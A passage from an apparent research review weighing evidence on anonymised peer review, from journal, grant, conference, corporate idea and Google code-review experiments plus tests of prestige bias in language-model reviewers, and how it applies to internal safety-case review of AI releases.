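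The experiment used one paper at one journal, and few AI companies employ anyone whose reputation exceeds their colleagues' by as much as Smith's exceeds Inoua's. On the other hand, the reviewers were anonymous to the authors, so they could not win Smith's favour by being generous, whereas reviewers inside a company can often win an author's favour that way.

### Stricter verdicts and missed errors

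Okike and colleagues (2016) planted errors in a manuscript to count how many the reviewers found. They made up a study of communication during surgery and submitted it to an orthopaedics journal, with the journal's cooperation. Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors' identities* (2016) reports that the manuscript contained five "subtle errors" and that 62 reviewers saw authors' names on it. The names belonged to two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Another 57 reviewers saw no names.

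According to Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016), 87% of the reviewers who saw the authors' names recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who did not. The reviewers who saw the names also rated the methods higher, but the two groups did not differ in how many errors they found. Reviewers in both groups found fewer than one of the five errors on average, according to the American Council on Science and Health's *Bias Found; Prestigious Scientists Publish Papers More Easily*.

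In its entry on MedPath, a clinical trials database, the team predicted that prominent names would make reviewers less likely to detect the errors. An eminent presenter's safety case might get a lighter review in the same way, but this trial found no sign of the effect. The test wasn't sensitive, though, because reviewers who saw no names found fewer than one error in five, which left little room for a famous name to lower that rate.

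Hiding the names therefore made reviewers harsher without making them better at finding errors. Because every reviewer received the same flawed manuscript, the experiment could not show whether the harsher verdicts reflected better judgment. A reviewer who rejects everything would arguably also have reached the right verdict. An experiment needs sound submissions as well as flawed ones to distinguish accuracy from harshness.

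Reviewers can usually tell sound safety cases from unsound ones to some extent, but a drop in approvals does not show that hiding names has made them better at it. Suppose a company receives 100 safety cases, 75 sound and 25 unsound, and its reviewers can't tell them apart. They approve 87% of each kind when they see names, passing about 65 sound cases and 22 unsound ones, and 68% of each when they don't, passing 51 and 17. Hiding names lets through about five fewer unsound cases, but a quarter of approvals are still mistakes, as before. The company could have achieved the same thing by leaving the names on and sending back a little over one in five of the approved cases at random.

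There is a little evidence that hiding authors' names improves the quality of reviews. In *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review*, a randomised trial from 1990, reviews of anonymised manuscripts scored 3.5 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.1 when the authors were named. A later trial at several medical journals found no such improvement. Quality ratings are also an indirect measure of whether reviewers caught the flaws that mattered.

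Harsh reviewers may also exaggerate the flaws they report. Tomkins and colleagues describe an experiment in which Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve published papers, under invented names and obscure institutions, to the journals that had printed them. Editors or reviewers recognised three. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious flaws in the methods. Either the original reviewers had missed those flaws or the later ones overstated them, but we can't tell which from the experiment.

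Peters and Ceci's experiment can't isolate the effect of the names, because they did not resubmit any papers under the original names for comparison. Some would probably have been rejected even under those names. When the machine learning conference NeurIPS put a sample of its submissions through two parallel reviews, the results implied that a second committee would accept only 38–64% of the papers that the first had accepted.

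### Redacted grant applications

Scores might also fall because removing a name can remove information. *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (Nakamura, Mann and colleagues, 2021) used 1,200 real applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to test whether hiding identities would narrow the gap in scores between Black and white investigators. Of these applications, 400 came from Black investigators, 400 from white investigators with similar earlier scores and backgrounds, and 400 from white investigators picked at random. Three reviewers scored the original version of each application and three scored a version without names or institutions, on a scale from 1 (best) to 9.

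Redaction worsened the average score of the matched white investigators from 3.89 to 4.05. The average for Black investigators barely changed, from 4.13 to 4.17. The gap between the groups fell by about half, from 0.20 to 0.10 standard deviations. However, the team's preregistered test of whether redaction affected the two groups differently was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). A secondary test with the randomly chosen white investigators was significant.

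Another team put invented names on NIH applications instead of removing the real ones and reported "little to no race or gender bias". *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* criticises that experiment because the team did not systematically check whether reviewers had guessed its purpose. Neither team designed its experiment to measure the effect of an investigator's reputation, although reputation may explain part of what Nakamura and colleagues found.

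They offer two explanations for the worse scores. The first is a halo effect, in which a good general impression of an applicant raises the score for the specific proposal. White investigators were more likely to have the reputations and connections that create such an impression, so they lost more when reviewers no longer knew who they were. The second is that the applications had lost context. The applicants had written for reviewers who would know their names, and a leading expert in some technique might have left out the details, expecting reviewers to know of their expertise. If so, scores should recover once applicants learn to write for anonymous review.

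A company reviewing safety cases should also want to catch any gap in the argument that only its author's reputation fills, because such a gap is a defeater. But redaction may remove real evidence too, and about 28% of the reviewers who read redacted applications disagreed that anonymised review could be fair, thorough and competent.

Redaction did not always hide the applicant's identity. Reviewers correctly named the investigator or research group for 22% of the redacted applications. Most didn't offer a guess, but of those who did, 78% were right. Preparing each redacted application also took two to eight hours, and checking it took another two to four. Nakamura and colleagues consider this too laborious for the NIH, but a company with a handful of major safety cases a year could easily spend the time.

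### Names that disappeared for other reasons

For a few years around 2000, staff at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a volunteer body that develops technical standards for the internet, unintentionally created an experiment. The IETF announced new proposals by email, and when submissions piled up before a meeting, staff often replaced some of the authors' names in the announcements with "et al." The proposals themselves still listed every author.

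Simcoe and Waguespack (2009), in *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, used these announcements to measure the effect of prominent names. Proposals from the pre-meeting rush might have done worse for other reasons, such as hasty writing. To account for this, the researchers compared the drop in publication when "et al." hid the name of a working group's chair, a position similar to a journal editor's, with the drop when it hid only the names of less prominent authors.

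Among 3,719 proposals from individuals, having a chair as a visible author raised the chance of publication by about 10 percentage points, from a base of 5.5%. Hiding the chair's name removed 6.6 of those points, or about two-thirds. *Status, Quality, and Attention*, the version published in 2011, puts the share at up to three-quarters. The estimate depends heavily on 127 proposals in which "et al." hid a chair.

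The chair's name seems to have helped the proposal by getting it read. People discussed a chair's proposal on more email lists when the announcement included the chair's name. In a safety review, the extra readers an eminent presenter attracts may find more flaws in the case, but a junior engineer's warning about a model may go unread.

Authors' names had no detectable effect on another 1,326 proposals, which working groups had more or less commissioned. The IETF published 47% of these and 7% of the individual proposals. The safety case for a company's flagship model is probably closer to a commissioned proposal, since reviewers will read it whoever wrote it. This suggests that names would affect it less than the two-thirds figure implies, although the commissioned proposals also had a group's support before the review began.

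Simcoe and Waguespack then asked whether the chairs deserved their advantage. If the IETF had held chairs to a lower standard, the proposals it published from them should have turned out worse. They found no clear difference in how often patents cited the work of chairs and of other authors, and later IETF documents cited the chairs' work more. They concluded that the names carried information about quality, but only tentatively, because people may cite prominent authors for their prominence and the evidence from academic citations was mixed. Once a company had enough approved cases, it could similarly compare how well those from senior and junior presenters held up after release.

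Reviewers for the machine learning conference ICLR could see authors' names until the conference hid them in 2018. *Does double-blind peer-review reduce bias?* (2021), by Sun and colleagues, compared scores from before and after the change, covering 5,027 submissions. The most prestigious authors' scores fell significantly, according to the summary in *Association between author metadata and acceptance* (2022). This drop would be expected if names had been inflating scores, but other changes between years, such as in who submitted or reviewed, could also have contributed.

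Comparisons of acceptances before and after a journal or conference hid authors' names have misled people. Tomkins and colleagues mention that the share of papers with a female first author rose after the journal *Behavioral Ecology* hid names, but it also rose at similar journals that had not. When the database conference SIGMOD hid names, one analysis found no effect on senior authors' acceptances, and a second analysis of the same data reached the opposite result. Comparing different conferences avoids the problem of timing, but the conferences differ in other ways. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compared 71 computer science conferences and found that newcomers had a smaller share of the papers where reviewers saw names, after allowing for each conference's size, age and reputation.

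### Language models as reviewers

An experimenter can show a language model the same paper under two names and get a fresh judgement each time, unlike with a human reviewer, because the model keeps no memory between separate requests. Leading machine learning conferences now use such models in reviewing or let reviewers use them. Searches found no public account of an AI company using one to review its own safety cases, but a company that did so would need to know how names affect the model's judgements.

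Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, gave nine models 252 papers from ICLR 2025, half of which the conference had accepted. They changed one fact about the author at a time. Most comparisons of the same paper under a highly ranked and a lower-ranked university were ties. Where the ratings differed, every model favoured the highly ranked university more often. For accepted papers, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite gave the higher rating to the highly ranked university in 25% of comparisons and to the lower-ranked one in 7%. For Ministral 8B, the figures were 4.3% and 1.5%.

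They also calculated a finer score from the probability that a model assigned to each possible rating. On this measure, Ministral 8B favoured the highly ranked university in 69% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 27%. Macharla Vasu and colleagues interpret this as a bias that training has masked. But the percentages show only how often one score was higher than the other, not by how much, so many of these differences may have been too small to change a decision.

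Some of the differences changed decisions. The model QwQ-32B raised 21.4% of the rejected papers above the acceptance threshold when they listed a highly ranked university, compared with 17.5% when they listed a lower-ranked one. It moved 3.2% of the accepted papers below the threshold when they listed a highly ranked university and 7.9% when they listed a lower-ranked one.

The models also responded to signs of an author's personal standing, which is closer to the situation in a company. Each model rated an author with 100 publications at top venues above one with none in at least 20% of comparisons, and rarely did the reverse. Nearly every model also favored senior researchers over undergraduates.

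For *Prestige over merit* (2025, revised August 2026), Howell, Wang and colleagues collected more than 400,000 responses from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini about ten published papers. They attached invented author names and one of four universities: Harvard, Stanford, or a less prestigious public university in the same state as either. Showing an author's identity cut recommendations to reject by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate. Papers from the less prestigious universities got lower quality scores in every field. Prestige had smaller effects on rejection, and most were not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

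Before the experiment, GPT-4o-mini had correctly identified who wrote six of the ten papers, because its training data included earlier drafts and press coverage. The researchers had to alter the titles and abstracts to prevent this. A company's own model might recognise a team's work just as easily if it had been trained on internal documents.

These models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and current systems may respond differently. Instead of relying on the published figures, a company could test its own reviewer model by submitting an old safety case a hundred times under the chief scientist's name, a hundred times under a new engineer's and a hundred times with no name. If the verdicts differed, the company could remove names before the model reviews a case. Telling the model to be fair would be less dependable, since Howell and colleagues cite research in which such instructions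 often produced only superficial improvements.

Hiding names would not make a poor reviewer model a good one. Howell and colleagues also cite analyses of more than 125,000 paper-review pairs, in which the scores from reviews written entirely by models were too close together to separate good papers from bad. Neither of the two name-swapping experiments included planted errors, so it is unknown whether these models find more flaws when they don't know the author.

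### How far the results carry over to safety review

In most of these studies, the same work got a better verdict under an eminent name, but the size of the effect varied, as did who was affected when names were hidden. Inoua's paper did better with no name than with his own, at least among reviewers who had accepted an anonymous invitation. Redaction at the NIH worsened white investigators' scores without improving Black investigators' scores. Tomkins and colleagues summarise an earlier trial by the economist Rebecca Blank, which covered 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review*. Hiding names made no significant difference to authors at the top or bottom institutions, but authors at middle-ranking ones lost an advantage. A company deciding whether a dangerous model is safe has most reason to worry about reviewers favouring eminent presenters, because that could get an unsound case approved.

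An AI company would struggle to repeat these trials on its own releases. It would need about 70 reviews with authors' names and 70 without to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the orthopaedics trial. With five major releases a year and six reviewers for each, collecting them would take nearly five years, or longer if reviewers of the same case tended to agree.

A company's reviewers would recognise their colleagues' work more often than scientists recognise that of strangers. Even in open science, according to research cited by Tomkins and colleagues, automated methods could identify who wrote anonymised papers 40–50% of the time, and 80% of the time for authors with at least 100 earlier publications. If a company's reviewers guessed correctly 80% of the time and then behaved as though they had seen the name, the 19-point effect in the orthopaedics trial would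 shrink to about 4 points. That may be too pessimistic, because Nakamura and colleagues got much the same results after they excluded reviews by people who had identified the applicant. Experiments on employees' ideas and on code review are more like internal review of AI releases, because reviewers and authors work for the same company.

Mistakes in journal review and AI release review also differ in how much harm they do. A journal that rejects a good paper usually does limited harm, since the author can send it elsewhere, and publishing a weak paper rarely injures anyone. Wrongly approving a dangerous model could be far worse than delaying a safe one. In the invented example of 100 safety cases, hiding names stopped about 5 unsound cases and 14 sound ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong approval does more than three times as much harm as a wrong refusal, which seems likely for a model that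 could cause a catastrophe.

A company that only wants stricter verdicts can set a stricter standard for everyone without hiding names. The case for hiding names would be much stronger if it helped reviewers find more flaws, but the orthopaedics trial did not find that it did. A company could test this on its old safety cases by planting known flaws in some, leaving others sound, and comparing the flaws reviewers report with and without names.

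## Studies of anonymised review inside companies

Reviewers inside a company may share a manager, a budget or an office with the person whose work they judge. Researchers have tested anonymised review under those conditions at a technology multinational, where managers rated employees' ideas, and at Google, where engineers checked each other's code. They learned how managers treat proposals from their own colleagues and how often employees recognise a colleague's work when the name is missing, but neither team measured status bias directly.

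### Employees' ideas at a technology multinational

*Blinded by the person?* (Dahlander, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment at a large information and communication technology company whose employees submit business ideas to an online platform. Volunteers trained by the company as innovation managers rate the ideas and recommend the mature ones for funding. Sixty managers signed up for the experiment and 38 finished. The researchers asked each manager to rate 48 ideas, drawn at random from 412 that colleagues had submitted in the previous six months. The ideas averaged about 120 words, and most had received little attention.

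For about half of the ideas, a manager saw the proposer's name, unit and location above the title. For the rest, the same line read "Submitted by: N/A". Every manager rated both kinds of ideas on a scale from 1 to 7, without knowing that the ratings were part of an experiment.

Dahlander and colleagues expected that hiding the proposer's details would lower scores overall, help women, and hurt people from the manager's own unit or country, who would lose an unfair advantage. The 1,837 usable ratings supported none of these predictions. The average score was 3.35 with the proposer's details and 3.29 without them. The estimates below also allow for differences between ideas, between managers and in the order of rating.

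| Ideas | Effect of hiding the proposer's details, in points | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All ideas | −0.10 | −0.22 to 0.03 |
| Extra effect if the proposer was a woman | 0.11 | −0.19 to 0.41 |
| Extra effect if the proposer was in the manager's unit | 0.03 | −0.42 to 0.47 |
| Extra effect if the proposer was in the manager's country | 0.14 | −0.25 to 0.54 |

The overall result is fairly precise, and seeing who proposed an idea raised its score by at most about a fifth of a point. The result for ideas from the manager's own unit is much less precise, because only 13% of the ratings, or about 240, were of such ideas. The published figures imply that scores had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so visible names could have given a manager's own unit an advantage of a little over a quarter of a standard deviation without the researchers detecting it. The gap between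 Black and matched white investigators in the NIH experiment was smaller than that.

Dahlander and colleagues did not test the effect of seniority. They cite other research on how hierarchy biases the evaluation of ideas, but the managers in their experiment did not see the proposer's rank, and the analysis did not compare senior proposers with junior ones. A manager might have recognised an eminent name, but the average could easily hide the effect. If 5% of the proposers were well known and their names added a full point to their scores, the average would move by only 0.05 points, well within the interval for all ideas.

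The researchers then repeated the experiment online with 1,543 people who had no connection to the company. Each rated ten ideas from successful crowdfunding campaigns, to which the researchers had attached men's names, women's names or no name. Among people who rated both named and unnamed ideas, hiding the name lowered scores by 0.06 points, a difference that was just statistically significant but too small to matter. Among people who rated only named or only unnamed ideas, hiding the name made no difference. Neither group scored ideas with men's names differently from those with women's names. The replication makes the result for gender much firmer, but it didn't test units or locations, and its participants had no colleagues to please.

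In a final vignette study, which asked people about a described situation, participants overestimated gender bias in the evaluation of ideas. A company that surveys its staff about bias in its reviews may therefore overestimate it too. It is unclear whether people also overestimate bias based on rank.

When Dahlander and colleagues showed the company their results, some employees attributed the null result to an engineering culture in which "ideas matter more than people". The online participants did not share that culture and showed no more bias, so it probably isn't the main reason. The researchers also offer an explanation that seems more useful, which is that most evidence of bias comes from judgements at least as much about a person as about an idea, such as whom to hire or which entrepreneur to fund. A 120-word idea for a logistics product can be good whoever thought of it, but reviewing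 a safety case resembles a hiring decision in that reviewers have to trust the team to have run its tests properly and reported them all. I therefore don't expect the null result to carry over fully to safety cases.

The researchers also left the wording of each idea unchanged. Dahlander and colleagues note that hiding the proposer's identity can't correct a bias that comes from an exciting or easily understood description. In a release review, that kind of influence would count as advocacy.

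### Favouritism in another company's records

Reitzig and Sorenson (2013), in *Biases in the selection stage of bottom‐up strategy formulation*, reached a different conclusion at a multinational consumer goods company. They analysed the company's records of innovation proposals and found that evaluators were biased in favour of ideas from their own unit. The records came from an initiative between 2006 and 2008 that drew some 10,000 ideas, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Innovation and the enemy within*. Middle managers acting as gatekeepers rated about 42% of the ideas favourably. The rate was nearly 16 percentage points higher for ideas from a manager's own unit.

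MBAChina's *Manager Favoritism Blocks New Ideas* reports that managers were less biased against other units' ideas when those units had high status, and most biased when the units were small or had low status. This result is about groups rather than individuals, but it suggests that outside reviewers might judge a prestigious research team less harshly than a small safety team.

Chance alone probably doesn't explain why the two studies disagree. A rise from 42% to 58% corresponds to a shift of about 0.4 standard deviations in the managers' underlying opinions, and the experiment at the technology company was precise enough to make an effect of that size unlikely. But the studies measured different things. Company records show how much better a unit's ideas do with its own managers, whatever the cause, while an anonymised experiment shows only how much of that advantage disappears when managers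 don't know whose idea it is.

A manager may prefer ideas from their own unit, even without knowing who proposed them, because they understand the problem, have heard the idea before or expect the unit to benefit. In the experiment by Dahlander and colleagues, managers rated ideas from their own unit about 0.17 points higher than other ideas when they could see who had proposed them, and about 0.20 points higher when they couldn't. The first figure was not statistically significant, so this is only an illustration, but it is the pattern one would expect if managers favoured familiar ideas rather than familiar people.

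The managers' tasks also differed. Managers at the consumer goods company decided whether an idea went further, while those at the technology company scored early ideas under little budget pressure. Dahlander and colleagues suggest that bias may appear only when people have to choose between proposals. Release review is more like the task at the consumer goods company, because its verdict has consequences.

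The records are therefore better evidence of whether reviewers will favour their own unit's work, and the experiment of whether hiding names would stop them. If the preference comes from familiarity or self-interest, choosing reviewers from other units would help an AI company more than hiding names. According to MBAChina, Reitzig and Sorenson similarly concluded that companies should be careful about which managers evaluate what.

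### Code review at Google

At Google, an engineer who wants to change the company's software must first get approval from at least one colleague, who reviews the change and may ask for corrections. In early 2019, Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues built a browser extension that hid the author's name from the reviewer (*Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*). They invited 1,650 engineers to try it, and 439 volunteered. They randomly assigned 330 of the volunteers to anonymised review and 109 to a control group that saw names as usual.

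Over about two weeks, 300 engineers in the anonymised group reported on 5,217 reviews, and 95 in the control group reported on 1,935. The people who wrote the code did not know about the experiment. After each approval, reviewers in the anonymised group said how certain they were of the author's identity and, unless they were uncertain, guessed the author's username.

The results depended heavily on how Google had chosen the reviewer. In most ordinary reviews, the reviewer works on the author's team. Google also requires readability reviews, in which an engineer certified in a programming language checks that the code follows good practice. It picks these reviewers at random from a queue, which holds hundreds of people for popular languages.

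| Reviewer's answer | Ordinary reviews | Readability reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Named the author correctly | 76.6% | 4.6% |
| Uncertain | 21.3% | 95.1% |
| Named the wrong person | 2.1% | 0.4% |

Reviewers who guessed which colleague's work they were reading in an ordinary review were right 97% of the time, compared with 78% for guesses in the NIH experiment.

Just over half of the reasons that reviewers gave for knowing who the author was concerned the part of the software being changed or the type of change. One reviewer knew that a colleague had been making a long series of similar changes. A quarter of the reasons involved contact between the two, usually started by the author. Links and descriptions that revealed the author accounted for 11%. Some reviewers identified the author by elimination. For example, if the system did not require approval from an owner of the code, the author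 had to be one of the owners.

Better software could fix the links, but it can do little about a reviewer who knows what everyone is working on. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest anonymous messaging for contact between authors and reviewers. They add that storing the messages with the change would preserve the reasons for design decisions.

Some of that contact was mild advocacy. Where reviewers explained why one side had contacted the other outside the review tool, the most common reason (31%) was that the author wanted to introduce the change, give context, or ask for a review or a quick answer. A presenter at an AI company who visits a reviewer to explain why a launch is urgent would reveal their identity and make their argument at the same time.

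### Effects on time, quality and fairness

Google's logs showed no statistically significant difference between the anonymised and control groups in how much active reviewing time changed during the experiment. It rose by about 10% in the anonymised group, but it rose in the control group as well. Both groups may have worked more carefully because they knew that researchers were watching. At the end of the experiment, 36% of the anonymised group said that anonymity had slowed them down, and 55% expected it to do so if Google adopted it permanently.

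In the anonymised group, 75% reported no effect on quality, 18% an improvement and 7% a decline. The researchers also counted rollbacks, in which engineers undo a change after it has gone into the shared code. Changes that the anonymised group approved were no more or less likely to be rolled back than changes the same people approved just before or after the experiment. In the control group, the odds of a rollback rose very slightly. Rollbacks are better evidence than reviewers' opinions, since a rollback can mean that somebody missed a fault, but they don't reveal faults that nobody noticed.

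Most reviewers in the anonymised group knew who the author was, so these comparisons show the effect of removing names but give much less evidence about the effect of reviewers not knowing the author. Murphy-Hill and colleagues tried separating the reviews in which people guessed the author from those in which they didn't. Reviewers who were very certain of the author took 34% longer than before the experiment, while uncertain reviewers took 16% less time. However, follow-up questions revealed that the unrecognised changes were often trivial ones that anybody could have written, and the researchers concluded that the two kinds of review were too different to compare. The NIH team's check, which left out reviewers who had identified the applicant, may have a similar weakness.

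Hardly any authors noticed a difference in fairness. In ordinary reviews, about 93% of authors in both groups felt they had been treated as fairly as they expected. Among reviewers, however, 31% said at the end that anonymity had made their reviews fairer, and 1% said it had made them less fair.

The reported change in power dynamics is more relevant to a presenter's standing. Of 198 reviewers who commented on the main benefit of anonymity, 65 said they had reviewed more thoroughly or neutrally because they could not rely on the author's expertise, authority or relationship with them. Some felt freer to criticise without wondering whether the author's status made it inappropriate. One wrote that not knowing whether the author was an expert "made me pay more attention to the content than I would have otherwise". Another admitted to approving changes from trusted colleagues without fully understanding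 them. The largest group, 71 people, could name no benefit or weren't sure of one, often because they had known who the author was.

These comments support the idea that reviewers search less carefully when they trust the author, an effect the orthopaedics trial did not detect. But the comments are recollections by volunteers who knew the purpose of the experiment, and if the volunteers did take extra care, the experiment found no matching increase in reviewing time over the control group.

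Murphy-Hill and colleagues did not measure whether bias fell, which they say would probably take a larger study. They argue instead that anonymised review is inherently fairer because it removes irrelevant details from the decision. That argument is weak for ordinary reviews at Google, where three-quarters of the reviewers still had those details. The researchers also suggest, as an untested hypothesis, that a reviewer who is 95% certain who the author is might behave differently because of the remaining doubt. This seems optimistic, because a reviewer who is afraid to contradict the chief scientist would still be afraid when 95% certain that the chief scientist is the author.

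### Why reviewers asked for a name

The extension had a button that revealed the author, but according to the logs, reviewers used it in only 47 reviews, or about 1% of the total. The figure is low partly because reviewers often already knew who the author was. If they used the button only when they did not know, they used it in roughly 3% of those reviews.

The researchers sorted 53 written explanations, some of which gave more than one reason:

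- Ten reviewers needed more background to judge the change.
- Eight needed to make sure that the author knew about other people with an interest in it.
- Seven had to check whether the author had permission. In one case, an author was adding a person to the list of owners of some code, and the extension had hidden who that person was.
- Six wanted to contact the author.
- Five wanted to give the author context that the author might lack, and three wanted to judge how much the author knew.
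- Five needed a link that the extension had hidden by mistake.
- Two wanted to thank the author, and two were curious.

The other 13 explanations were unclear. Hardly any of the clear ones involved judging the code by its author's reputation. Reviewers mostly wanted facts about the change or its author's role, and a submission could include many of those without naming the author. For example, a safety case could state that its author had access to the raw test logs but did not help to train the model.

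Missing context was still the most common complaint at the end of the experiment. Of the 233 reviewers who described the main drawback, 111 mentioned missing context, and 48 said anonymity made it harder to settle a point by talking to the author. In most cases, reviewers seem to have put up with these problems rather than press the button.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues recommend that companies keep such a button, show the author's time zone so reviewers know when to expect a reply, and reveal the author's name once the reviewer has approved the change. They also suggest starting with changes that need little background knowledge, where reviewers are less likely to recognise the author. Reviewers were much less keen on seeing an author's level or length of service, and more of them thought showing these was unwise than thought it worthwhile.

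### From an experiment to an everyday tool

Google later built anonymised review into its code review software, Critique, which replaces the author's name with an anonymous animal's. Murphy-Hill explained in *Using research to make code review more equitable* (2022) that the company hoped to narrow demographic gaps in "pushback", which is conflict that an author sees as unnecessary when a reviewer blocks a change. Jill Dicker, the engineer who built both versions, described the results with Murphy-Hill and Anita Sarma in a chapter of *Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion in Software Engineering* (Damian, Blincoe and colleagues, 2024).

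By then the feature had been in use for more than two years, but only for reviewers who chose to turn it on. Dicker's team decided against letting authors request it, because reviewers might take the request as a sign of distrust. If mostly people from marginalised groups asked for anonymity, the request would also be a clue to who they were. The team acknowledges that reviewers who already worry about their own bias are the most likely to opt in, while others might benefit more. At an AI company with the same opt-in rule, the senior reviewer who is surest of their own objectivity could decline to use it.

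Authors' names still appeared in linked bug reports, test results, folder names and sometimes the code itself. Email was the worst problem because Critique sends one message to the author and all the reviewers, which showed the author's name in the list of recipients. Many reviewers relied on these shared threads, and after two years the team's best solution was still to tell anonymous reviewers to filter the messages out of their inboxes. The software also hid the names of automated programs that submit routine changes, so some reviewers tried to have a conversation with one.

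The team departed from the earlier recommendations only by having Critique reveal the author when a code change goes into the shared code, rather than when the reviewer approves it. They did this because Google's reviewers often approve a change while some of their comments are still unresolved.

Nobody has published evidence that the feature reduced bias at Google. Such evidence is hard to get, according to the chapter in Damian and colleagues, because managers want proof before they impose anonymised review on a whole organisation, but researchers need many users to detect an effect. The chapter also leaves open whether reviewers should see an author's seniority. Junior engineers at Google get more pushback than senior ones, which might mean that reviewers discriminate against them or that senior engineers write better code. Dicker's team could not tell which from the data, and a company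 would face the same uncertainty if junior staff's safety cases failed review more often.

### A small group that knows every project

Release review at an AI company is much more like Google's ordinary reviews than its random ones. A few senior people review a few large projects, and they probably already know which team trained the model, who designed the tests and who wants the launch. A safety reviewer may also have only three or four teams to choose between, whereas a Google reviewer had to identify one engineer at a very large company. Safety reviewers could well guess correctly more than 77% of the time.

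Anonymity is harder to keep with a panel, because one reviewer who recognises the author can tell the others. If three reviewers each guessed the author independently at the rate found in Google's ordinary reviews, the chance that none of them would know the author is about 1%. At the rate found in readability reviews, it is about 87%. Real guesses would not be independent, since the same clue may give the author away to all three reviewers, but the difference would still be large.

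An AI company could get closer to the second figure by dividing up the review. Someone from a large pool of engineers could check whether the scripts score the tests correctly, whether the statistics are sound, or whether the summary matches the raw results. These checks take skill but little knowledge of the project's history, so the company could assign them at random and leave out the names. The core group would then judge the overall argument, knowing who wrote it.

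Google's randomly chosen reviewers were checking for good programming practice, so the experiment provides no evidence that strangers to a project would find a deep flaw in its safety argument. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite research at Microsoft in which reviewers made more useful comments on code they had worked with before. Such familiarity probably also helps reviewers recognise the author, so a company may have to give up some expertise to gain anonymity. Security could shrink the pool of reviewers further, since few employees should see a detailed account of how a model might escape its sandbox.

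A company can easily measure how often its reviewers correctly guess who wrote an anonymised document. It could remove the names from several old safety documents, give them to reviewers who had not seen them, and ask who wrote each one and how they could tell. If most reviewers named the right team, hiding names from that group would accomplish little, and their explanations would show whether better redaction could help.

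The larger pool could also help the company detect status bias. Dahlander and colleagues think hiding names may be most useful on a small scale, to find out where biases exist before a company changes its procedures. Collecting enough reviews from real releases would take years, but a company with several hundred engineers could give each of them one section of an old safety case, labelled with a senior author's name, a junior author's name or no name, and have results within weeks. But the test would measure how engineers respond to a name, and the executives who decide on releases might respond differently.

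## Whether structured written review reduces the presenter's influence

A company that can't stop reviewers from recognising an author can still try to limit how much the author's name and the presentation of the case affect them. One way is structured written review, in which each reviewer answers set questions in writing, usually before any discussion. Proposals for it tend to combine four practices: set questions, separate ratings for the parts of a case, independent writing before the reviewers talk, and someone assigned to attack the case.

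Researchers have mostly studied these practices one at a time, in hiring, grant review and small-group decisions. Hardly any of these studies varied who presented the proposal, so most of the evidence about status bias is indirect. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reviewed experiments on peer review and concluded that changing a review system often changes how reviewers behave, and sometimes their scores, but that it is less clear whether it improves their judgement.

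### Set questions

Set questions reduce advocacy because the presenter no longer decides what reviewers consider. If every reviewer has to write down how many attacks the team tried and what happened in each, a team that focuses its slides on thirty-seven blocked attacks can't avoid the three that got through. For this to work, someone outside the team has to write the questions, preferably before the team prepares its case.

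Structured written reviews could use the existing checklist by Barrett and colleagues, because it covers faults in reasoning as well as biases. One item is whether any part of the case relies on the conclusion it is supposed to support. In their example, a team cites a test as evidence that a model lacks an ability, then notices that whoever built the test had assumed the model lacked it. Another is whether key terms keep the same meaning throughout. For example, "uplift", the extra help a model gives an attacker, might have a strict meaning in the main claim and a looser one in the claims that support it.

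*Gender and disciplinary differences in grant proposal peer review*, an analysis of 39,280 reports, found that reviewers addressed the funder's criteria but varied considerably in how much they focused on them. It suggested more structured formats as a possible remedy but did not test any.

A famous name can also affect reviewers' answers, as the Nobel laureate's did in the finance experiment. Reviewers there were asked for opinions, which they could base on the author's reputation. They would find it much harder to rely on reputation when reporting findings, such as which log files they opened and how many failed runs the files contained. No study here compared the two kinds of question, but answers about findings would at least record how thoroughly each reviewer looked, so the company could give less weight to cursory reviews.

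### Rating the parts before the whole

*A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2019) proposes the Mediating Assessments Protocol, in which people rate each part of a decision separately before making an overall judgement. The protocol is meant to limit the halo effect of a good first impression. One of the paper's examples is a board considering whether to buy a competitor.

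1. The team investigating the purchase identifies the key issues, such as cost savings and hidden liabilities.
2. It writes a chapter on each issue and ends the chapter with a rating of how strongly that evidence alone argues for or against the deal.
3. The board takes the chapters in order. Members consider, first individually and then as a group, whether to accept or change each rating.
4. Nobody comments on the deal as a whole until the board has finished the ratings, unless a fact such as accounting fraud ends the discussion.
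5. The board looks at all the ratings together, discusses the deal and votes.

Almost all the support for the protocol comes from research on hiring interviews. Kahneman and colleagues cite dozens of studies in which structured interviews led to more accurate decisions than unstructured ones. They also describe Kahneman's work for the Israeli Army in 1956, when he found that interviewers' overall impressions predicted recruits' performance poorly. He had the interviewers score six attributes separately, including punctuality and sense of duty, and the average score predicted performance better than an intuitive judgement after an unstructured interview. An intuitive judgement made after the scoring was also useful, and combining it with the average worked best.

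For business decisions, the article gives one example, a venture capital firm under an invented name. Its members said the protocol saved time and pointed to several investments where they thought it had led to a better decision. Kahneman and colleagues add that the quantitative effects "will take years to assess".

It is easier to learn what works in hiring, because an employer eventually sees how its recruits perform and can check which ratings predicted it. An AI company may never learn which of the cases it approved were unsound. The simple average that worked for recruits would also be dangerous in a safety case. If a case has seven components that must all hold, and reviewers rate six of them 9 out of 10 and the seventh 2, the average is 8 even though the case fails on the seventh. Kahneman and colleagues also recommend assessing make-or-break issues first, which suits a safety case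 much better.

The protocol should weaken advocacy that depends on a good story, since the venture capital firm bans summary narratives until the ratings are complete. It may do less to reduce the influence of the presenter's status. In the board example, the team that writes the report also chooses the issues and proposes the first rating. If a chief scientist proposed a 9, everyone would start from that number, and a junior reviewer would need some courage to give a 4. The company could avoid this by having reviewers rate each component before they see the presenter's rating.

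### Writing before talking

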